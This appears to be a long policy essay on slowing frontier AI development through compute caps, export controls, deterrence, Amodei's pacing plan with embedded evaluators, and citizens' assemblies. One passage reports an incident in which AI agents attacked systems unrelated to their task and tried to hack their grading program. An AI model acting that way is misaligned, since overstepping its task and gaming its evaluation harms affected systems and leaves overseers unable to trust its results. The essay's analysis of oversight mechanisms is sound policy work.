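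*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026) for the evaluation organisation METR, examines the losses of 13 models that OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code. From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

This doesn't show that a compute cap would weaken seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the usual relationship as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. A sudden acceleration therefore suggests much larger training runs, much better methods or both. Only better methods weaken the cap, and we can't tell from the loss figures alone how much they contributed.

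In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president had described the model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research coming together at once. On this view, the company applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power it previously couldn't exploit. The fast decline would slow once the backlog ran out.

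In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi, 2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces during that period, which may distort the comparison, and the sample of code was small. But he thinks the acceleration is probably real. He also quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks a very large part of the speed-up in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If so, the cap could weaken faster than in the example of yearly halving.

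Loss also leaves out the later stages of training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, confirms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve.

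Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss alone. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast (plausibly 35 to 75 per cent as fast) as at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Aguirre's cap is broader because it also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. But to lower the cap at the right speed, a regulator would need to know both how much compute went into each model and how well the model performed.

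### American chip controls as a test

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which gives some idea of how well a government can control compute. Nvidia soon designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just within the first limits, so the government had to tighten the limits in 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024.

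By Aguirre's figures, the upper part of that range would be enough for a training run at his cap. But smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers. Someone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place would need about 150 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from satellites or a power company.

Chinese developers could also get round the controls legally by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The rule is too new to judge, but its effectiveness will depend on data centres knowing which companies are behind their customers.

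The lost access seems to matter. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. That would seriously delay the company but not stop it.

This shows that a government enforcing a ban must know who is using chips and for what, as well as where they are. Aguirre's scheme would do better here than the original export controls, because the chips would report their work wherever they were. Another advantage is that China would have agreed to the limit, whereas export controls give it a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which American officials cannot inspect.

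### Enforcement by threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect voluntary pauses to end the race between superpowers. They propose a system of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the others with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Rivals might secretly corrupt a training run or, if necessary, bomb a data centre.

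Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they want states to agree on which acts would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and make the centres more transparent to rivals.

The argument assumes that leaders believe a rival with superintelligence could dominate them, that they can see the project coming and stop it, and that the rival would rather lose the project than fight a war. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stresses that there must be a point at which outsiders can detect the project's progress and still have time to interrupt it. Even then, sabotage may not achieve much, because a state that loses a data centre can keep copies of its models and everything its researchers have learned.

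AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is mainly about detection. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and leave nothing to photograph. The Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Intelligence agencies would also have many laboratories to watch, and a breakthrough might happen faster than they could confirm it. Spies who can monitor a rival may also be able to steal its methods, which could speed up the race.

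False alarms could be as dangerous as missed projects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies would detect such a project 80 per cent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm in a given year is then 4 per cent and the chance of a false one is 9.5 per cent, so about seven alarms in ten would be false. Even with fairly good intelligence, a government could end up attacking an ordinary data centre. Each side also knows the other may strike on weak evidence, which gives it a reason to strike first.

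Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into permanent dominance. They argue that the temptation to sabotage would exist whether or not anyone endorsed MAIM, so it is better to regulate sabotage. This is a good reason to agree on warnings and limits, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. Inspectors with a right of entry could reduce that problem far more than spies could.

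Threats may therefore work better as support for a treaty than as a replacement for one. MIRI discusses an earlier proposal of this kind, in which members of an agreement would be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter" in a country outside it. But any version gives the most power to states with strong intelligence services and armed forces, and a smaller country they wrongly accused would have nowhere to appeal.

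### Whether policing a ban recreates central control

A ban needs someone to enforce it, and the enforcer might become too powerful. Aguirre mainly replies that few people would need to be watched. A few large companies could verify compliance, and most computer users would notice no change. Regulators would see how much computation took place but not the data or the models. National governments could enforce the rules without a world police force. This is far less intrusive than the surveillance Bostrom imagined, in which everyone wears a camera.

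But whoever monitors a few companies can still gain great power if everyone else depends on those companies. Under Aguirre's system, whoever issues the permits to compute can switch off a model by withholding them. These permits could go to particular users, unlike Buterin's hardware pause, which would stop all industrial AI or none. A government might therefore cut off a critic or a foreign competitor. By default, the company that sold the chips would control the permits. Aguirre suggests that several authorities could share this control, with a minimum number of signatures required for each permit.

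He concedes in a footnote that, within one country, his system "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". He still considers it much safer than a merger between a government and the leading AI companies, because a government that can only forbid superintelligence has less power than one that owns it. This is his strongest argument, but it weakens as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on licensed chips.

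The number of sites may not stay small either. Aguirre's threshold for closer verification is a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second. By his estimate, that took about 1,000 H100 chips, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which together cost roughly $5 million. If the agency cut the threshold eightfold to offset three years of better algorithms, about a dozen B200s would reach it. Toner objects to permanent nonproliferation because holding back a fixed ability means watching more and more people, and that objection applies here. The reply that few sites need watching is therefore convincing for the first years of a ban, but much less so for the 20 years that ControlAI wants.

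*A Narrow Path* also has the problem that a single body would do all frontier development. The limits on its work would make this body less dangerous than MacAskill's project, but its members would still have to stop it from secretly breaking those limits.

A ban also does little by itself to spread the power of the AI that remains. Aguirre suggests that governments put some of the tax they collect from AI companies into funds that own shares in those companies and pay dividends to citizens. He would also require AI assistants to put their users' interests first. These measures could reduce the companies' influence, but they need separate laws, which the companies might oppose.

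### Who could lift the ban

Under Aguirre's treaty, the international agency would set the cap in discussion with member states. It could raise the cap if developers offered something close to mathematical proof of safety. Aguirre wants a worldwide discussion before any decision to go further, but he doesn't propose a voting rule. The first members would be the few countries that make advanced chips, so a small group of governments could end the ban for everyone.

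Until there was a treaty, the American president could end the pause alone. Such limits can change quickly, as chip controls already have. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, sales that earlier rules had blocked.

ControlAI's 20 years would give researchers time to develop a science of intelligence, after which people might build much more powerful AI under human control. A 2026 scenario from the forecasters behind "AI 2027" is a little faster. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on safety and on spreading the technology's power. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific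 consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories did not settle who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

Better algorithms make the voting rule especially important because they weaken the cap every year that the members fail to lower it. If every change required unanimous agreement, no single government could raise the cap, but one government could slowly end the ban by blocking each reduction. The members could avoid this by making the cap fall on a fixed schedule unless they voted to stop it. With a yearly halving, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would fall to about 10^24 in ten years. If algorithms improved more slowly than the cap fell, the ban would gradually spread to AI it was meant to allow, and a single government could block the vote to correct it.

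## A coordinated slowdown checked by outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies make AI more capable at a slower rate, so that safety work can keep up, and let outsiders check that they are doing so. His plan is milder than a ban on superintelligence, and companies could start it immediately, while a ban needs a treaty that governments may take years to negotiate. Each company would go on building its own models, and no single body would run the slowdown.

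Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when campaigners first called for one. He compares studying the dangers of that period's models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Two developments persuaded him that a slowdown now makes sense. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

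He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time on alignment, or getting AI to do what people intend.

### The three steps

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
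2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The steps can overlap, and Anthropic committed itself to the first without waiting for anyone else.

Embedded evaluators matter to the plan because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. An evaluator with access to a company's internal systems could see whether it had started a training run or was using its newest model to help design the next one. If the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, evaluators' reports could give each company enough confidence to do so.

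Rivals responded quickly. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, wrote only "Dario is right." Of the two, only Altman made a commitment, and it was specific enough for outsiders to check. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Demis Hassabis of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were also in favour, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed.

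Employees of frontier laboratories have also written an open letter on the subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) links to it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* when he asks what pacing means in practice. Employees have some power here because the companies compete hard to hire them. Amodei says that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

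### Five principles for a law

Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November. It outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government testers, or private ones with a licence, examine the models. They can block both releases and training inside the company.
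3. Outside evaluators work inside each company, as in the September plan.
4. A company must wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. When a model reaches certain levels of capability, the company may not continue training or deploy it unless safety and security have improved to match.

A company that complied could still face lawsuits if it failed to take reasonable care. This is a weaker form of liability than Aguirre's, which would apply to the most dangerous systems even if nobody was at fault. States could also pass stricter laws in most areas.

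The second and fifth principles go well beyond the September essay because they would give somebody the power to stop a company, which brings back the problem of who holds that power. Amodei wants a qualified agency to have discretion over the waiting period, and an agency that could also stop training could favour one company over another. It would still have less power than MacAskill's joint project, because it could obstruct frontier models but would not own any.

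### How the speed limit would work

The fourth principle is the newest. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, the biggest question in the debate about pacing is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to do routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human involved. He thinks no company should do this. The waiting period is meant to separate the two. He suggests a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which the agency could increase substantially.

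Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although it can use the model for safety and security work.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone disaster by 84 days, and only if AI made no progress during the waits.

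But progress would continue, because researchers would keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 14/*r* days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 14 × (1 − 1/*r*) days. The table applies the same formula to the legal waits that Amodei suggests, using hypothetical speed-ups.

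| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

With a 1.5-times speed-up, Häggström's six generations would take only 28 days longer under Anthropic's rule, compared with 180 days longer under a 90-day wait.

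A long wait would have a stronger effect if AI began to produce a new generation of models every few weeks. Each model would have to wait 90 days before it could help build its successor, so a company could produce no more than about four generations a year this way. A 14-day wait would allow 26. The longer wait could prevent the fastest kind of intelligence explosion, even though it would barely slow companies at today's pace. But it applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements unless the law counted them together.

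### What Anthropic says it has done

Parekh lists the other measures Anthropic announced with the second essay. The company has postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Dozens of technical staff have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. It has restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse.

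Amodei notes that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay from these measures could make Anthropic lose its lead. But the effect on the overall pace is modest. If Anthropic has been progressing at twice its former rate, as METR estimates, and all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, it would make about 1.77 times as much progress in that year as it used to (2 × 46/52). In practice it would lose less, because other research continues while pretraining is paused.

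The pause in releases slows development even less. It protects the public from misuse, but Anthropic can still use an unreleased model for its own research after the 14 days. If the pause lasted, the company would have better AI than anyone outside it, which is one way power over AI could become concentrated.

Amodei calls the measures experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to keep any of them permanently.

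### What an evaluator can see, publish and stop

Anthropic began the first step on 15 October. It gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In an announcement about a second evaluator, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk directly to employees. Earlier evaluators mostly tested finished models, so they could miss a danger that arose in training or a decision to ignore a warning.

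News reports described METR's right to publish in conflicting ways. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic had no veto over METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes stressed that Anthropic could require redactions. Both are correct. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removal and whether a finding depended on what was missing. METR published its main conclusions freely, but without most of its best evidence.

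Redacting secrets that would help competitors makes sense in a plan to slow the race, but it leaves the company with part of the choice about what to disclose. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei arguing for evaluators because, although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The company could send the full text to a regulator bound to secrecy, so that someone besides METR could check the evidence.

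METR can warn the company and, if the company ignores the warning, tell the public, but it has no power to stop anything. It works very differently from the bank supervisors Amodei offers as a precedent, as a comparison with the federal supervisors of America's national banks shows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Supervisors of national banks |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for access | The company's invitation | The law |
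| Source of money | Donations | Compulsory fees from banks |
| What they can see | What the company agrees to show | Any records they demand |
| What they publish | Reports, with the company's redactions | Little, since most findings are confidential |
| What they can stop | Nothing | Unsafe practices, and in the worst case the bank itself |

METR tells the public more than a bank supervisor does, but a supervisor doesn't need publicity to be effective. In 2018, for example, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it fixed its management failures, and lifted the limit only in 2025.

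Supervisors may not use their legal powers in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve concluded in a review that its staff had not acted forcefully enough. An evaluator with the power to halt a training run might also hesitate, because halting it would be very expensive and the evidence would often be uncertain. The law could reduce this problem by requiring that certain findings automatically halt the run until the company has answered them.

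### The White House Accord

President Trump at first rejected pacing. Grech reports that he said it would give China an advantage and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". But on 29 September he hosted the companies at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

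According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the board.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories described the accord as "morally binding". It creates no legal obligations, as Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out, and no regulator could fine a company for breaking its promises. The government could still informally pressure such a company, because it buys AI and controls export licences for chips. But without published rules, it could use the same pressure against a company it disliked for other reasons.

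The accord extends outside auditing to companies that had not promised it, including Nvidia, whose chief executive opposed pacing. Companies therefore seem to agree more easily on audits than on limits to their speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. The audits could still help a later slowdown by giving companies practice in letting outsiders check their work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also describes the commitments as voluntary, but Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering making them binding.

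### Whether Anthropic slowed down

On 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They relied mainly on an Anthropic index that combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

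*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article by Chan and Huamani (2026), reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR also found no shortage of compute or data that would soon hold Anthropic back. But the estimate covers tasks that a program can grade, and the acceleration may be smaller on work that is harder to define.

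Most of the year METR measured came before Amodei's first essay, and all of it came before Anthropic announced its waiting period. So the report is good evidence that Anthropic was speeding up when Amodei called for a slowdown, but it can't show whether the company has slowed since. Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about it. Amodei had already cited the acceleration as a reason for pacing, so he was not hiding the general trend.

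Anthropic was less open about the size of the acceleration. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was therefore defensible but misleading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was low in mid-July, but also thinks those models may already have passed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have discovered either point without this kind of access.

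METR also relied on interviews with staff, and employees who are unsure what they may share will probably say less. Companies could write down in advance what employees may tell evaluators, and let an outside body hear complaints.

In his second essay, Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI while calling for restraint. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. He considers Anthropic's standards still woefully inadequate and notes that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place.

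### Pay and independence

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who writes critically about technology executives, says he believes Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which could revise them when they became inconvenient. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there, and that if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He expects evaluators to fail much as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed to restrain the energy company Enron.

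The comparison with Andersen does not fit METR very well. Andersen earned more than $50 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, while METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. The comparison fits Accenture better, because Accenture sells businesses help with using AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but it concedes in its Accenture announcement that there is no settled way to fund them.

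A compulsory levy on frontier companies could pay evaluators properly without letting any company choose who assessed it. Evaluators may also leave to work for the companies they assess, a familiar problem in banking, where American law requires senior examiners to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and unable to do anything Anthropic does not permit. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw.

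METR's November reports are a partial answer. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR told the public that the company's published risk report understated the acceleration, so friendship did not keep it from publishing awkward findings. The complaint about size is harder to answer. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working for eleven weeks. More funding could solve this, but only a law could stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement whenever it likes. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, also object to evaluators whom the companies themselves engage.

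### Competition law and the leading companies

Amodei acknowledges that the second step of his plan may be illegal without government help. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among the largest AI companies to improve their products more slowly looks like one. A safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

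Antitrust law is strict for good reason. In 1969 the American government accused the large carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. AI companies that met to discuss the pace of development could agree to postpone expensive safeguards or keep prices high. Congress could instead authorise specific agreements and require the companies to publish them, or an agency could set the pace itself. Anthropic's waiting period avoids the problem because the company adopted it alone.

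Karpf also fears that Amodei wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already runs, which would cost its rivals more than Anthropic. This concern has some merit, since a new challenger would face all the requirements just as it reached the frontier, while established companies would already have staff and procedures for them. But the rules would exempt smaller developers. The speed limit might even help companies that are behind. Anthropic's version applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so a company that was still catching up could use its newest model immediately.

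### What pacing can achieve without China

Trump's complaint about China is serious, because only American companies and their allies would take the first two steps. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is nine months, the Americans halve their speed and the Chinese keep theirs. The lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after 18 months. The Americans would then be nine months behind where they would otherwise have been, a delay equal to their original lead. A gentler slowdown would use up the lead more slowly but gain the same nine months of delay in total.

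If China doesn't take part, a slowdown can therefore delay a given level of capability by at most 6 to 12 months before Chinese companies reach it first. Amodei hopes for a year or two. The 6-to-12-month limit may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly. Amodei would also lengthen the lead over China with tighter controls on chip exports, and Mowshowitz supports the three bills that Amodei recommends for this purpose.

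Amodei also wants coordination with China and welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but it provides no verification. Embedded evaluators would be the obvious way to provide it, but China would be unlikely to trust American evaluators or admit them to its laboratories, and American companies would worry that Chinese inspectors could steal their methods. The third step therefore still needs something like the inspections and hardware controls in Aguirre's plan.

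Häggström believes a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, without waiting for China or anybody else. He supports a position called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). Amodei replies to such demands that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are great. They disagree mainly about whether safety research can succeed in the time available. If it can't, a lead of a few months helps little, because whoever builds the system first loses control of it.

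### Whether promises delay laws

Gyges suspects that offering METR as a check on Anthropic is an attempt to avoid real oversight. Voluntary measures can make a law seem unnecessary, especially when the companies help to design both. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that outsiders would test their systems before release. More than three years later, Amodei was still asking Congress to make such testing compulsory. But Congress has struggled to pass many kinds of technology law, so the promises may not have caused the delay. Voluntary measures can also make legislation easier to pass. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks like those several had already adopted.

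Anthropic's own lobbying complicates Amodei's case. A federal bill drafted by the company leaked in October. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it would have displaced so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei's November essay instead says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. A law based on the essay would make companies meet his five principles regardless of the effect on their profits, while one based on the draft could replace some of the few existing binding rules with a weak federal standard.

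## A global citizens' assembly to set the pace

Amodei's plan would let American companies, and later perhaps an American agency, decide how fast AI advances. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), published 11 days after Amodei's first essay, proposes that a citizens' assembly decide instead. Its members would represent humanity's diversity and not answer to any AI company or national government.

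### Two linked races

Landemore and Tang describe one race between AI companies and another between the United States and China. The two are linked because American companies and officials oppose binding rules by arguing that China will win if America slows down. Ending the race between the countries would remove the companies' best excuse for opposing those rules.

They think both races are stag hunts, in which each player prefers to hold back as long as the others do. On this view, no world authority is needed to punish racers if each player can see that the others are holding back.

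An example with invented probabilities shows why the link matters. In the stag hunt described earlier, restraint is the better choice only if the chance of the other side holding back is above 75 per cent. Suppose an American company needs both its American rivals and China to hold back, and puts the chance at 90 per cent for its rivals and 60 per cent for China. If these are independent, the chance that both hold back is 54 per cent, so the company races. Even perfect monitoring of its American rivals would raise that chance only to 60 per cent.

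According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Embedded evaluators can help with verification, but the company they evaluate engages them and defines the risk thresholds they apply. A competitor might suspect the thresholds were too generous, and the Chinese government would have even less reason to trust them. An assembly with no stake in any company could be a more credible judge of whether the pace was acceptable.

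A global citizens' assembly would make the standard more trustworthy, but not necessarily the information about whether companies were meeting it. Its members can't inspect data centres themselves, so they would depend on what evaluators told them. If China didn't let evaluators in, the assembly could not assure anyone that Chinese companies had slowed down.

The American government may not see the race as a stag hunt either. President Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). A leader who believes this would have no reason to stop, even with proof that China had. The assembly would first have to change what leaders want, perhaps by changing what voters demand of them.

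In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) also argues for something firmer than assurance, comparing the companies' pledges with the period before the Montreal Protocol, when few firms gave up gases that damaged the ozone layer. In Tang's account, investors made managers switch only after the treaty set a date for ending the use of those gases. An assembly could recommend a similar deadline for AI, but governments would have to make it binding.

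### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a temporary group of ordinary people who study a public question and recommend what to do about it. It resembles a jury, but it deals with policy and usually has only the power to advise. Most assemblies follow roughly these steps:

1. A public authority sets the question. Ideally, it also promises to respond to the answer in a particular way.
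2. Organisers invite a large random sample of the population. Most people ignore the invitation.
3. A second lottery chooses members from the volunteers, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region, education and similar traits. Members usually receive some payment for their time.
4. Members hear from experts and campaigners with different views, and question them.
5. They discuss the evidence in small groups. Facilitators try to stop anyone from dominating.
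6. They draft recommendations, vote on them and publish the result.

The second lottery is necessary because volunteers are not typical of the population. Suppose 3,000 people volunteer for 100 places, and 1,800 of them are graduates, although graduates make up only 30 per cent of the population. The organisers reserve 30 places for graduates and 70 for everyone else. Each graduate then has a 1.7 per cent chance of a place, and each non-graduate a 5.8 per cent chance. This corrects the balance of education but can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as the confidence to speak to strangers about politics.

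Snohomish County in Washington State recently held an assembly on how its local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 residents met over three weekends, worked for more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

There is good evidence that this extra time and discussion can change views. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend and compared them with a control group that stayed at home. On the most divisive proposals, Democrats and Republicans who took part generally moved closer together. The European Union has shown that people can deliberate across borders and languages. The EU has completed ten panels with about 2,000 randomly selected citizens, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*,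 an essay in favour of government by lottery.

### The design for a global assembly

Landemore had set out a broader plan in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It has three tiers, so that people would have something to use if time ran out:

- **A consultation by chatbot.** AI companies use their own products to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months. The draft can show where regions disagree.
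- **An online deliberation.** Participants talk to each other in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of the first draft.
- **Assemblies and referendums.** Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, which the United Nations would be the natural body to convene, approves, amends or replaces the earlier text.

The result would be a global constitution for AI. Landemore compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it. Countries or companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on compute and chips.

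The August plan is about what AI is for, and the September proposal is about how fast it should advance. The pace needs regular review as models change, whereas a constitution can last for decades. An assembly could perhaps do both by writing general principles and then meeting at fixed intervals to decide whether the pace still met those principles.

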